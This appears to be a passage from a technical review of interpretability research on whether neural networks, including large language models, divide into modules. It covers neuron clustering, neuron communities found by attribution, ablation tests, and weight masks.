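Lange and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. In each layer they looked for the clusters with the highest modularity score *Q*, using similarity between neurons in place of connection weight. The upstream measures mostly gave similar clusters to one another, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones, and were only slightly more similar to them in trained networks than in untrained ones.

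"Grouping neurons by function" is therefore ambiguous. Neurons that all respond to vertical strokes may not contribute to the same answers. These networks were tiny, and digit recognition may not divide naturally into sub-tasks. The two kinds of cluster might agree better in larger networks or on other tasks, but researchers would have to check.

The same experiments help explain the previous section's finding that dropout made networks more clusterable. Dropout raised *Q* more than L1 or L2 regularization did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons inside each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had turned off. A high *Q* can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

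### Sorting neurons and texts together

A digit classifier has ten possible answers, so it is fairly easy to say what a group of its neurons might be for. A language model does too many things for researchers to list them all in advance, so Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons and text samples at the same time. Each module is a set of neurons together with the texts that activate them most.

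The researchers used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 8,400 texts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing. They didn't give the sorting algorithm the categories. For each neuron *i* and text *j*, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over all the words in the text, and then expressed the result, *A*ᵢⱼ, in standard deviations above or below that neuron's average across texts.

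Suppose we have *K* modules, where module *k* contains the neurons *U*ₖ and the texts *S*ₖ. The algorithm tries to maximise the product of two scores:

- Activation modularity is the average of *A*ᵢⱼ over all pairs in which the neuron and the text belong to the same module.
- The balance score is *K* / Σₖ (1 / (|*U*ₖ| × |*S*ₖ|)), where |*U*ₖ| and |*S*ₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module *k*.

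Without the balance score, the best partition might have one huge module and many tiny ones. If 100 neurons and 100 texts are split evenly between two modules, with 50 of each per module, the balance score is 2,500. If one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each, the very small module lowers the score to about 2, although the ordinary average of the two module sizes (9,801 and 1) would be 4,901.

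The algorithm can't try every partition because there are far too many, so it starts from a rough one, which can come from a simple method such as k-means. It keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest product. Then it keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It alternates between these two passes until nothing moves. No single move can improve the final partition, but a better one may still exist.

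Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five existing clustering methods. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, where the balance score and the product are in millions:

| Method | Activation modularity | Balance | Product | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
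| Agglomerative | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

The high product isn't surprising, because the other methods don't try to maximise it. The last column is a fairer comparison. It shows how often a simple linear classifier identified a text's category from the average activity of each of the ten modules. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The new modules beat the nearest competitor by only two percentage points, and by about the same margin when there were twenty modules. Module activity clearly carries information about the kind of text, but so does the activity of groups from ordinary clustering.

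To find out what each module was for, the researchers had a language model summarise the texts that activated the module most. When the 3-billion-parameter model was divided into ten modules, one was labelled "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, several narrower programming modules appeared, including one for analysing and debugging code. In another example, the summaries included short, direct queries and text in languages other than English. These labels describe kinds of text but don't explain what the neurons compute when the model reads that text.

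Yu and colleagues call their modules "decoupled", but they ran no ablations or other interventions. Their evidence is that each set of neurons is unusually active on its own texts and less active on the others. Strong activity on coding texts doesn't show that the model needs those neurons to write code, because later layers may not use their output or other neurons may cancel it. The method also has to put every neuron in exactly one module, even if the neuron matters for all kinds of text or for none.

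### Neurons that matter together

Shilov and colleagues group neurons by their influence on the model's predictions rather than by their activity. They define a neuron community as a set of neurons that influence predictions together across many prompts. The "an" group described earlier is one of thousands they found in Llama-3.1-8B.

They begin by estimating how much each MLP neuron matters for the next word, or more exactly the next token, since models process text in words and pieces of words. If the neuron's activation is *h* and the model gives its favourite next token the probability *p*, the neuron's attribution score is

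*a* = |*h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h*|.

The derivative measures how quickly log *p* changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by *h* gives a straight-line estimate of how much log *p* would fall if the neuron were set to zero. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 has a score of 0.6, so removing it should lower log *p* by about 0.6, which multiplies the probability by about 0.55. The estimate can be wrong when the true relationship is curved, but one forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all the neurons.

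Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to arithmetic by a different method. For ordinary addition, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known ones. For questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 known ones.

The researchers then scored neurons on ten million prompts, plus about half a million chosen to bring out particular behaviours. Half of the ten million came from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. They left out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons.

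Next they built a graph that joins neurons when they appear in these lists together unusually often. A simple count of shared prompts would be misleading, because neurons that matter on many prompts will often coincide by chance. They therefore use a z-score, which compares the count with what chance would produce:

*z* = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the count.

Suppose two neurons each matter on 100 of 10,000 prompts. If they were unrelated, we would expect both to matter on about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 prompt, with a standard deviation of about 1. If both matter on 30 prompts, the z-score is close to 29. Now suppose two other neurons each matter on half of the prompts. We would expect both to matter on 2,500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 25, so a count of 2,530 would give a z-score of only 1.2. Both pairs exceed the expected count by about 30, but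 this is good evidence of a connection only for the first pair.

Shilov and colleagues keep an edge only if the two neurons coincide at least five times and the z-score is at least 8. They then use the z-score as the edge's weight, so the weight measures how certain the connection is rather than how strong it is. For example, with ten million prompts, two unrelated neurons that each matter on 1% of them would coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 31. A pair with the same frequencies would reach a z-score of 8 at about 1,250 coincidences, only 25% more than chance.

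The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, divides this graph into communities. It looks for the partition with the highest value of

Σ (edge weight inside the community − γ × number of pairs of neurons in it),

where the sum runs over all communities. Merging two communities raises this value only if the average edge weight between their neurons is greater than γ. A low γ therefore gives large communities, and a high γ gives small ones. Since no single setting suits every behaviour, the researchers used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They discarded communities of more than 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each of which was in the lists for more than 20% of prompts.

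### Three causal tests

So far a community is only a set of neurons with correlated attribution scores. Shilov and colleagues test it by ablation on new prompts, measuring the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence. If *p* gives the original probabilities and *q* the probabilities after the ablation, then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)),

summed over every possible next token *t*. It becomes large when a token that was likely becomes very unlikely.

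Imagine a model that can predict only two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If an ablation changes these to 0.63 and 0.37, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.63) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.37) ≈ 0.19. If it changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.79.

The researchers choose some or all of the layers that a community spans and run three tests in those layers:

- Community necessity: removing the community's neurons must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
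- Sufficiency: keeping the community and the always-on neurons, but removing all other MLP neurons in these layers, must roughly preserve the prediction, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing all MLP neurons in these layers except the always-on ones must change the prediction, again with a divergence of at least 0.7.

The layer test is needed because some layers contribute almost nothing to some predictions. Keeping any group of neurons in such a layer, or none, would barely change the prediction. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. In the two-word example, the likely word's probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.63 and the community would still count as sufficient.

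The "an" community passes these thresholds easily. As reported earlier, the median divergence was 4.99 without its six neurons, and 0.053 with only those six and the four always-on neurons in their layers. The model's most likely next token initially had an average probability of 0.57. That probability changed by an average of 0.42 when the researchers removed the six neurons, but by only 0.08 when they kept them and removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers.

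The community is also specific to its function. The full version passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". However, the ablation hardly affects common expressions such as "to give you an example", presumably because the model has other ways to complete them.

Removing the six neurons also did more damage than removing every MLP neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones (the larger removal gave a median divergence of 3.15). Perhaps some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. If so, the community isn't isolated from the rest of its layers, even though it can work without them.

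### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests on the 10.3% of held-out prompts mentioned earlier. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained". This means only that a small group of neurons accounts for what the MLP neurons of at least one layer contribute to one prediction. All the other layers and all of the attention keep running. The researchers also measure and remove neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so everything the model computed at earlier tokens remains in place.

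The share falls to 8.7% if a single community has to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. If communities are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the share is still 6.7% for one layer and 2.5% for eight.

Because there are thousands of communities and each can pass in different sets of layers, some will pass by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and randomly exchanged neurons between them within each layer. This preserved the number of neurons each community had in each layer and how often each neuron appeared overall. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, while the real ones explained 9.94%.

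Both figures come from a smaller experiment with one million prompts, not from the run that gave 10.3%, but the ratio is probably similar. The real communities explain more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. Still, 2.91% is high for random groups, probably in part because some communities depend mainly on a single neuron. In a community that copies words from earlier in the prompt, for instance, removing one of the seven neurons raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If such a neuron produces most of the effect alone, a shuffled group that includes it could work almost as well, whatever its other members are.

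The same experiment shows that grouping by activity is risky, because strong activity is a poor guide to which neurons the model needs for a prediction. When Shilov and colleagues chose the top neurons by the size of their activations, without the derivative, the communities explained only 2.72% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Choosing them by activations standardized for each neuron gave 2.53%, and choosing them by the derivative alone gave 6.31%. Yu and colleagues used a different model and averaged over whole texts, so these results don't prove that their modules would fail such tests.

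### What the communities do

Some communities have simple functions. A group of nine neurons, each in a different layer, determines whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". Without it, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is". Eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 help with addition, and 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 help with multiplication, including finding prime factors and converting kilometres to miles. Two neurons in layer 29 lower the probability of the word "fraction".

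For a broader picture, Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 communities that they found with γ = 256 and that explained at least ten held-out prompts:

| Kind of behaviour | Share of the prompts they explain | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Holding down particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
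| Finishing partly written words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these behaviours are local patterns in text, such as finishing "each other" or closing a bracket. Grammar has few communities, but each applies to many prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, recalling facts and copying from the prompt, is closer to what people usually want to understand about a language model. All the communities at this setting together explain 5.7% of held-out prompts, so retrieval and computation accounts for less than 0.2% of them. The labels, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate, are more useful for showing the range of behaviours than for measuring it.

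The method is also likely to miss more complicated behaviours. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they appear and others may add them at the end, but the method examines only the end. Each setting of γ also puts every neuron in a single community, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours, and pooling the six settings only partly solves this. Rare behaviours may not occur often enough to produce strong edges. The 10.3% therefore doesn't mean that the method fully explains one prompt in ten, and small groups of neurons might explain more than this figure suggests.

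### Are single neurons good building blocks?

These communities consist of ordinary neurons, which many researchers had stopped trying to interpret because they seemed too polysemantic. Several works from 2026 argue that the researchers gave up too soon. If so, grouping neurons is more promising, because the members of a group will be easier to understand.

Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because they often measured the output of an MLP block, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient for the behaviour, and removing them almost completely destroyed it. As in Shilov and colleagues' work, the neurons had to be the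 ones that influence the output.

A bolder argument comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Shilov and colleagues also did much of their work. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this view, a neuron's functions usually develop from one another, but they can look unrelated to someone who sees only the end result. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

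Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron may do one job when positive and another when negative. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because they share a history, a neuron can be "clean" and still require a long description.

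The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because a rough description of the topic may be enough to rule it out.

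Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons look more consistent when we examine both what activates them and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases the researchers sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

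In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is partly meant to anticipate problems no one has seen yet. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not help much with unusual situations, and the same concern applies to neuron communities found using text from web pages and Wikipedia.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because the router has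 already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with k-means made neurons look almost as selective, though inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear function, nobody could read that many descriptions to understand one prediction. Arora and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the strength of the group's activations changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named a different state's capital. This is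 good evidence that the groups play different roles in that prediction, but the analysis leaves out 234 neurons and covers only one prompt. Arora and colleagues say that researchers need principled ways to cluster neurons.

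## Do the groups found in a trained network do separate jobs?

A clustering algorithm set to find sixteen groups will find sixteen, even in a network with random weights. To learn whether the groups do separate jobs, researchers need to compare them with groups chosen in some other way. They can start from a partition and look for each group's job, or start from a job and look for the neurons or weights that do it.

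### Are clusters different from random groups?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, started from partitions made by the spectral clustering described earlier. They reasoned that in an ideally modular network, each group does one sub-task that the network needs and no other group does. Each group should therefore show what they call importance (removing it hurts performance) and coherence (its neurons respond to related features of the input).

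The researchers divided small and medium-sized networks into 16 clusters and networks trained on ImageNet into 32. Some partitions used the weights, and others used correlations between the neurons' activity. Because neurons at different depths do different things, the researchers split each cluster into subclusters, one per layer. They compared every subcluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, because a subcluster might otherwise look important only because it was large.

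They took four measurements:

- Accuracy drop: how much accuracy the network loses without the group.
- Class range: the largest drop for any one class minus the smallest. It is high if the group matters for some classes and not others.
- Visualization score: how strongly a single image can activate the whole group, when an algorithm designs the image for that purpose.
- Output entropy: how uncertain the network is about the class of that image.

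Hod and colleagues gave each subcluster a percentile *p* among its random groups, where a low *p* means more important or more coherent. They combined the results for a network using the Fisher statistic, which is the average of −ln *p* and has an expected value of 0.98 by chance. A subcluster that ranks above all 19 random groups has *p* = 0.025 and contributes 3.69, while one that ranks below all 19 contributes only 0.03. If half the subclusters ranked above all their random groups and half ranked below, the statistic would be 1.86, far above chance, even though the subclusters would be no better than random groups on average.

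They therefore also report an effect measure, the average of 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the subcluster's value and μ is the mean for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference between the subclusters and their random groups. The table gives the Fisher statistic and then the effect measure for partitions of the whole network based on weights.

| Network | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualization score |
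|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 1.72 / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 / 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | not tested |

Across all the ways of partitioning, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. But in 13 of the 20, the effect measure was below 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was 0.68, which means removing a typical subcluster did roughly half as much damage as removing a random group. The clustering found some unusually important groups and many unimportant ones. A partition that merely separated influential neurons from uninfluential ones would produce the same pattern,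 so this isn't good evidence that the groups do separate jobs.

The evidence for coherence is better, since visualization scores were significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases. The largest effect came from clustering the CIFAR-10 network's neurons by activity, one layer at a time. An image could activate these groups about twice as strongly as random groups. But this test is partly circular, because a single image should be able to activate neurons with correlated activity together. Partitioning by weights avoids this problem, but the gains were at most about 20%.

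Redundancy could also make a group look coherent, because near-copies of a neuron respond to the same images. Hod and colleagues checked this with networks trained without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies. Removing a typical subcluster from these networks did about as much damage as removing a random group, or slightly more, so redundancy doesn't seem to explain the importance results. But the visualization results they print for these networks are identical to the ablation results, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them whether redundancy explains the coherence.

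These tests also remove only the part of a cluster that lies in one layer. If a module carries out a computation over several layers, removing the part in each layer separately may not reveal what the module does.

### Finding the weights that do a job

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with jobs instead of groups, and looked for the weights each one uses. They searched individual weights because two jobs can use the same neuron but different weights.

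They first trained a network on all its jobs and froze the weights. To find the weights for one job, they gave each weight *i* an adjustable number *l*ᵢ and kept the weight with probability

σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)),

which starts at 0.9. At each step, they drew a random mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. They ran the masked network on examples of the one job and adjusted the numbers *l*ᵢ to reduce

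error on the job + α Σ *l*ᵢ.

The sum pushes every probability down, so a weight tends to be kept only if it is necessary for the job. Keeping or removing a weight is all-or-nothing and has no useful derivative, so the researchers used a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments. At the end, they kept the weights whose probability was above 0.5. They chose α by training a mask on all the jobs together, raising α until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly.

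Csordás and colleagues used the masks to look for two properties that a modular network should have. The first is specialisation, using different weights for very different jobs. The second is reuse, using the same weights whenever the same job recurs.

The specialisation test used networks trained to either add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which encourages sharing. The reuse test used networks trained to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could compute both sums. The table gives the feedforward networks' accuracy in per cent. Job 1 is addition in the specialisation test and *a* + *b* in the reuse test.

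| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those for job 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for job 1 | 13 | 69 | 20 | 94 |
| Only those for job 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for job 2 | 20 | 17 | 92 | 21 |

Removing the multiplication weights ruins addition too, so the masks for the two operations don't show a double dissociation, although they look like two clean modules in the rows that keep one job's weights. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two overlapped most in the input and output layers. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either set of weights left both operations at 6% or below. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend somewhat to specialise, although the separation is limited.

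In the reuse test, by contrast, removing the weights for one sum barely affects the other, so the network has learned addition twice. Part of this separation is unavoidable because the two sums have separate inputs and outputs. When the researchers removed only the hidden-layer weights for one sum, accuracy on the other fell to about 62%, which suggests more sharing than the table does. They also confirmed that their method can detect reuse by editing a network so that both sums had to use the same hidden weights. The two masks then overlapped almost perfectly.

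### Why doesn't the network reuse its modules?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing a module is difficult because the network must first bring data from different places into the same format. The same weights have to both move and transform the data, so learning a second copy of the module may be easier.

Researchers tried to make reuse easy by training a network on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed order. They gave each task a new first layer, which could undo the shuffling so that every later layer could stay the same. Even so, tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network began to run out of unused ones. The amount of sharing therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity a network has.

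The result was similar on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into actions. After training networks on all the commands, the researchers trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks performed much worse on the combinations with "jump" that the subset left out. The subset's other commands should have been enough to preserve a general rule for "twice", so the original networks seem to have used extra weights for particular combinations.

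This lack of reuse makes networks harder to interpret, because understanding one adder wouldn't tell us how the network's other adders work or even that they exist. But it may not be universal. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence on functional modularity as mixed, citing later work in which language and vision models often divided tasks into modular subnetworks without being explicitly trained to.

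A mask identifies weights that are sufficient for a job, but they may not be necessary. When Csordás and colleagues left all the input and output weights in place and removed only the hidden weights for one sum, the network still got about 90% of both sums right. The hidden layers apparently contained other subnetworks that could do the job.

Training a mask could create an ability instead of finding one, since other researchers had obtained useful networks by masking random weights. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only half of a network's layers. The masked and unmasked halves usually still worked together, which suggests that the masks had preserved the original computation. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports similar specialisation after scoring each weight on how much its removal would change the output. The weights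 that scored highest for a rule preserved performance on that rule better than on other rules.

### Classes and operations

Hod and colleagues found little evidence that groups in an image classifier specialize in particular classes, such as cats or trucks. The class range was significantly above chance in only two of 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network, and the effect measure was below 1 in every case. Output entropy gave significant results in only four of 20 cases.

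The groups may still have had distinct jobs. A group that detects curves or fur is useful for many classes, so removing it might lower accuracy on all of them. Specialising in an operation can therefore make a group less likely to specialise in a class. Hod and colleagues give an example from networks trained on the side-by-side digit sums described earlier, in which almost all the first-layer groups responded mainly to one half of the image, although neither half determines the answer. But a first-layer neuron responds to the left half simply because its large weights come from there, so this example provides little evidence about deeper layers.

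Csordás and colleagues found weights that seemed to be used for only one class. When they trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy on the tenth fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other nine barely changed. Without the weights for "airplane", the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

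The two results are compatible, because weights that matter for one class can be scattered over many clusters. The weights may also be less specialised than the mask result suggests. If the mask is trained on examples that never include an airplane, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so training can reduce the error by removing weights that merely make that answer more likely.

### How separate do modules have to be?

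Béna and Goodman built their network from two modules, so they didn't have to find them. Each module received one digit, and the modules specialised only weakly even when the modularity score *Q* was above 0.4.

With 25 neurons in each module, 625 connections are possible in each direction. At *Q* = 0.4, about 69 of them are present, and about 90% of all connections between neurons lie inside the modules. Those 69 can carry much more than the one bit that the modules need to exchange. A single connection in each direction gives *Q* = 0.498, so going from 69 connections to one changes *Q* by less than 0.1, although specialisation rises sharply in this range. In Filan and colleagues' most clusterable MNIST networks, only about 30% of the connection weight stayed inside a typical group, although they used twelve groups instead of two.

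Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small network to identify each digit from one module's activity, tested how well a shared readout could identify the digits after they silenced a module, and checked how similar a module's activity was across inputs with the same digit. For each method, they calculated how much more closely a module was linked to one digit than to the other. Specialisation is 1 if each module is linked only to its own digit, and 0 if each is linked equally to both.

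Suppose we can read a module's own digit from its activity with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 90%. Guessing gives 10%, so rescaling to correct for chance turns these into (0.95 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.94 and (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.89. If the other module has the same accuracies for its own digit and the other one, specialisation is only about 0.06, even though we can read each module's own digit very accurately.

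As connections became sparser, all three measures rose in the same way, so the result is less likely to depend on one definition of specialisation. But they all measure which digit a module has information about, and a module's job may be something else. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident module's output as its answer, one module often came to make most of the decisions. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and providing context could be considered separate jobs.

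Specialisation also changed while a network was processing an input, so a single permanent label for each module would miss some of its behaviour. Specialisation dropped as soon as modules with many connections communicated. When the two digits appeared at different times, both modules began to specialise on the first digit, and the module whose own digit came second switched to it when it arrived.

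*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network to be clusterable during training concentrated its weights inside the modules, but the modules didn't develop meaningful roles. Béna and Goodman also report a gap between structure and function.

### Do large language models have separate parts?

The strongest evidence for separate jobs comes from much larger networks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

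Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the answers and selected the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Clustering the tasks by their shared neurons produced groups that largely matched the four domains.

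Han and colleagues then disrupted the neurons for one task and tested the model on the others:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation, and it is a stricter test than a comparison with random neurons, because the neurons for every task matter for something. The pattern is also unlikely to merely reflect vocabulary, because GPT-2, which can represent word meanings but couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

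However, the separation is far from complete. Two random sets of this size would share at most about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks from different domains share at least 30 times as many neurons as expected by chance. Two tasks from the same domain still have mostly different neurons, so a domain isn't a single compact module. Because Han and colleagues selected neurons by task, their results don't show that dividing the network by its connections would produce the same groups.

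Comparisons with chance also depend on how chance is defined. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) examines small sets of weights in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. One set, with 0.17% of the weights, predicts the next token from the current one alone. Another, with 0.93%, is the best subnetwork of its size at predicting text in general, and it contains 38% of the first set. A random 0.93% of the model's weights would contain 0.93% of the first set on average. But both sets might favour the same parts of the model, so the researchers chose random weights separately within each part, which raises the chance level to about 2.5%. The overlap is 15 times this level, compared with about 40 times the level from the simpler method.

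### Jobs that share neurons

A partition puts each neuron in one group, so it can't represent two jobs that use the same neurons in different combinations. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks show that this can happen, since they had partly separable directions but no separable groups of neurons. Searching for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the double-dissociation score only from 0.00 to 0.08, so the result wasn't just due to a poor choice of groups. But when Saha and colleagues replaced tanh with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, groups of neurons alone scored 0.59. A small change to the architecture can therefore determine whether a partition of neurons works.

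In Swin-Base, an image model, separate sets of directions distinguished the content of a picture from its artistic style much better than separate sets of neurons did. If the style part works, the images it treats as most similar should share a style more often than the images the content part treats as most similar. They shared a style 1.1 times as often with neurons and 16 times as often with directions, which didn't have to be at right angles. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0 with neurons and 5.3 with directions. Directions also separated syntax from meaning in language models much better than neurons did.

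These results don't contradict Han and colleagues', since syntax and meaning are both part of language and may be more entangled than language and arithmetic. Saha and colleagues ran no ablations on the image and language models, so their results show that the models represent the two kinds of information in different directions, but not that the models use them separately. Directions are also less convenient than groups, because each direction can involve every neuron in a layer. A researcher who finds the direction for style still has to explain how all those neurons produce it.

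### Can imperfect modules still be useful?

A group doesn't have to be perfectly separate to save researchers work. Hod and colleagues present their method as a screen for groups that deserve closer study, not as an explanation of what those groups do. This seems reasonable if researchers allow for false positives. About one in twenty groups will beat all 19 random groups it is compared with by luck, so a network with 200 groups should produce about ten false positives even if none of the groups is special.

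Narrowing the search could save researchers more work in language models. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models Han and colleagues studied, has about 2.3 million MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% for a task is about 2,300. Someone investigating an arithmetic error could start with those and search further only if they don't explain it. These neurons depend on others, but those would matter less at first because the researcher only needs a good place to start.

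Imperfect modules are much less useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. After we remove the module for a dangerous task, another part of the model may still be able to do it, as the spare subnetworks in Csordás and colleagues' adders show. Removing a module may also damage other abilities. Disrupting the neurons for a physical reasoning task lowered accuracy in other domains by only 4.1% on average, but the model could still have completely lost the ability to do one of the tasks in those domains.

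## Can the weights themselves be split into parts instead of the neurons?

Partitioning neurons works poorly when one neuron serves several mechanisms, or when one mechanism uses a little of many neurons across several attention heads and layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may help store this fact and others.

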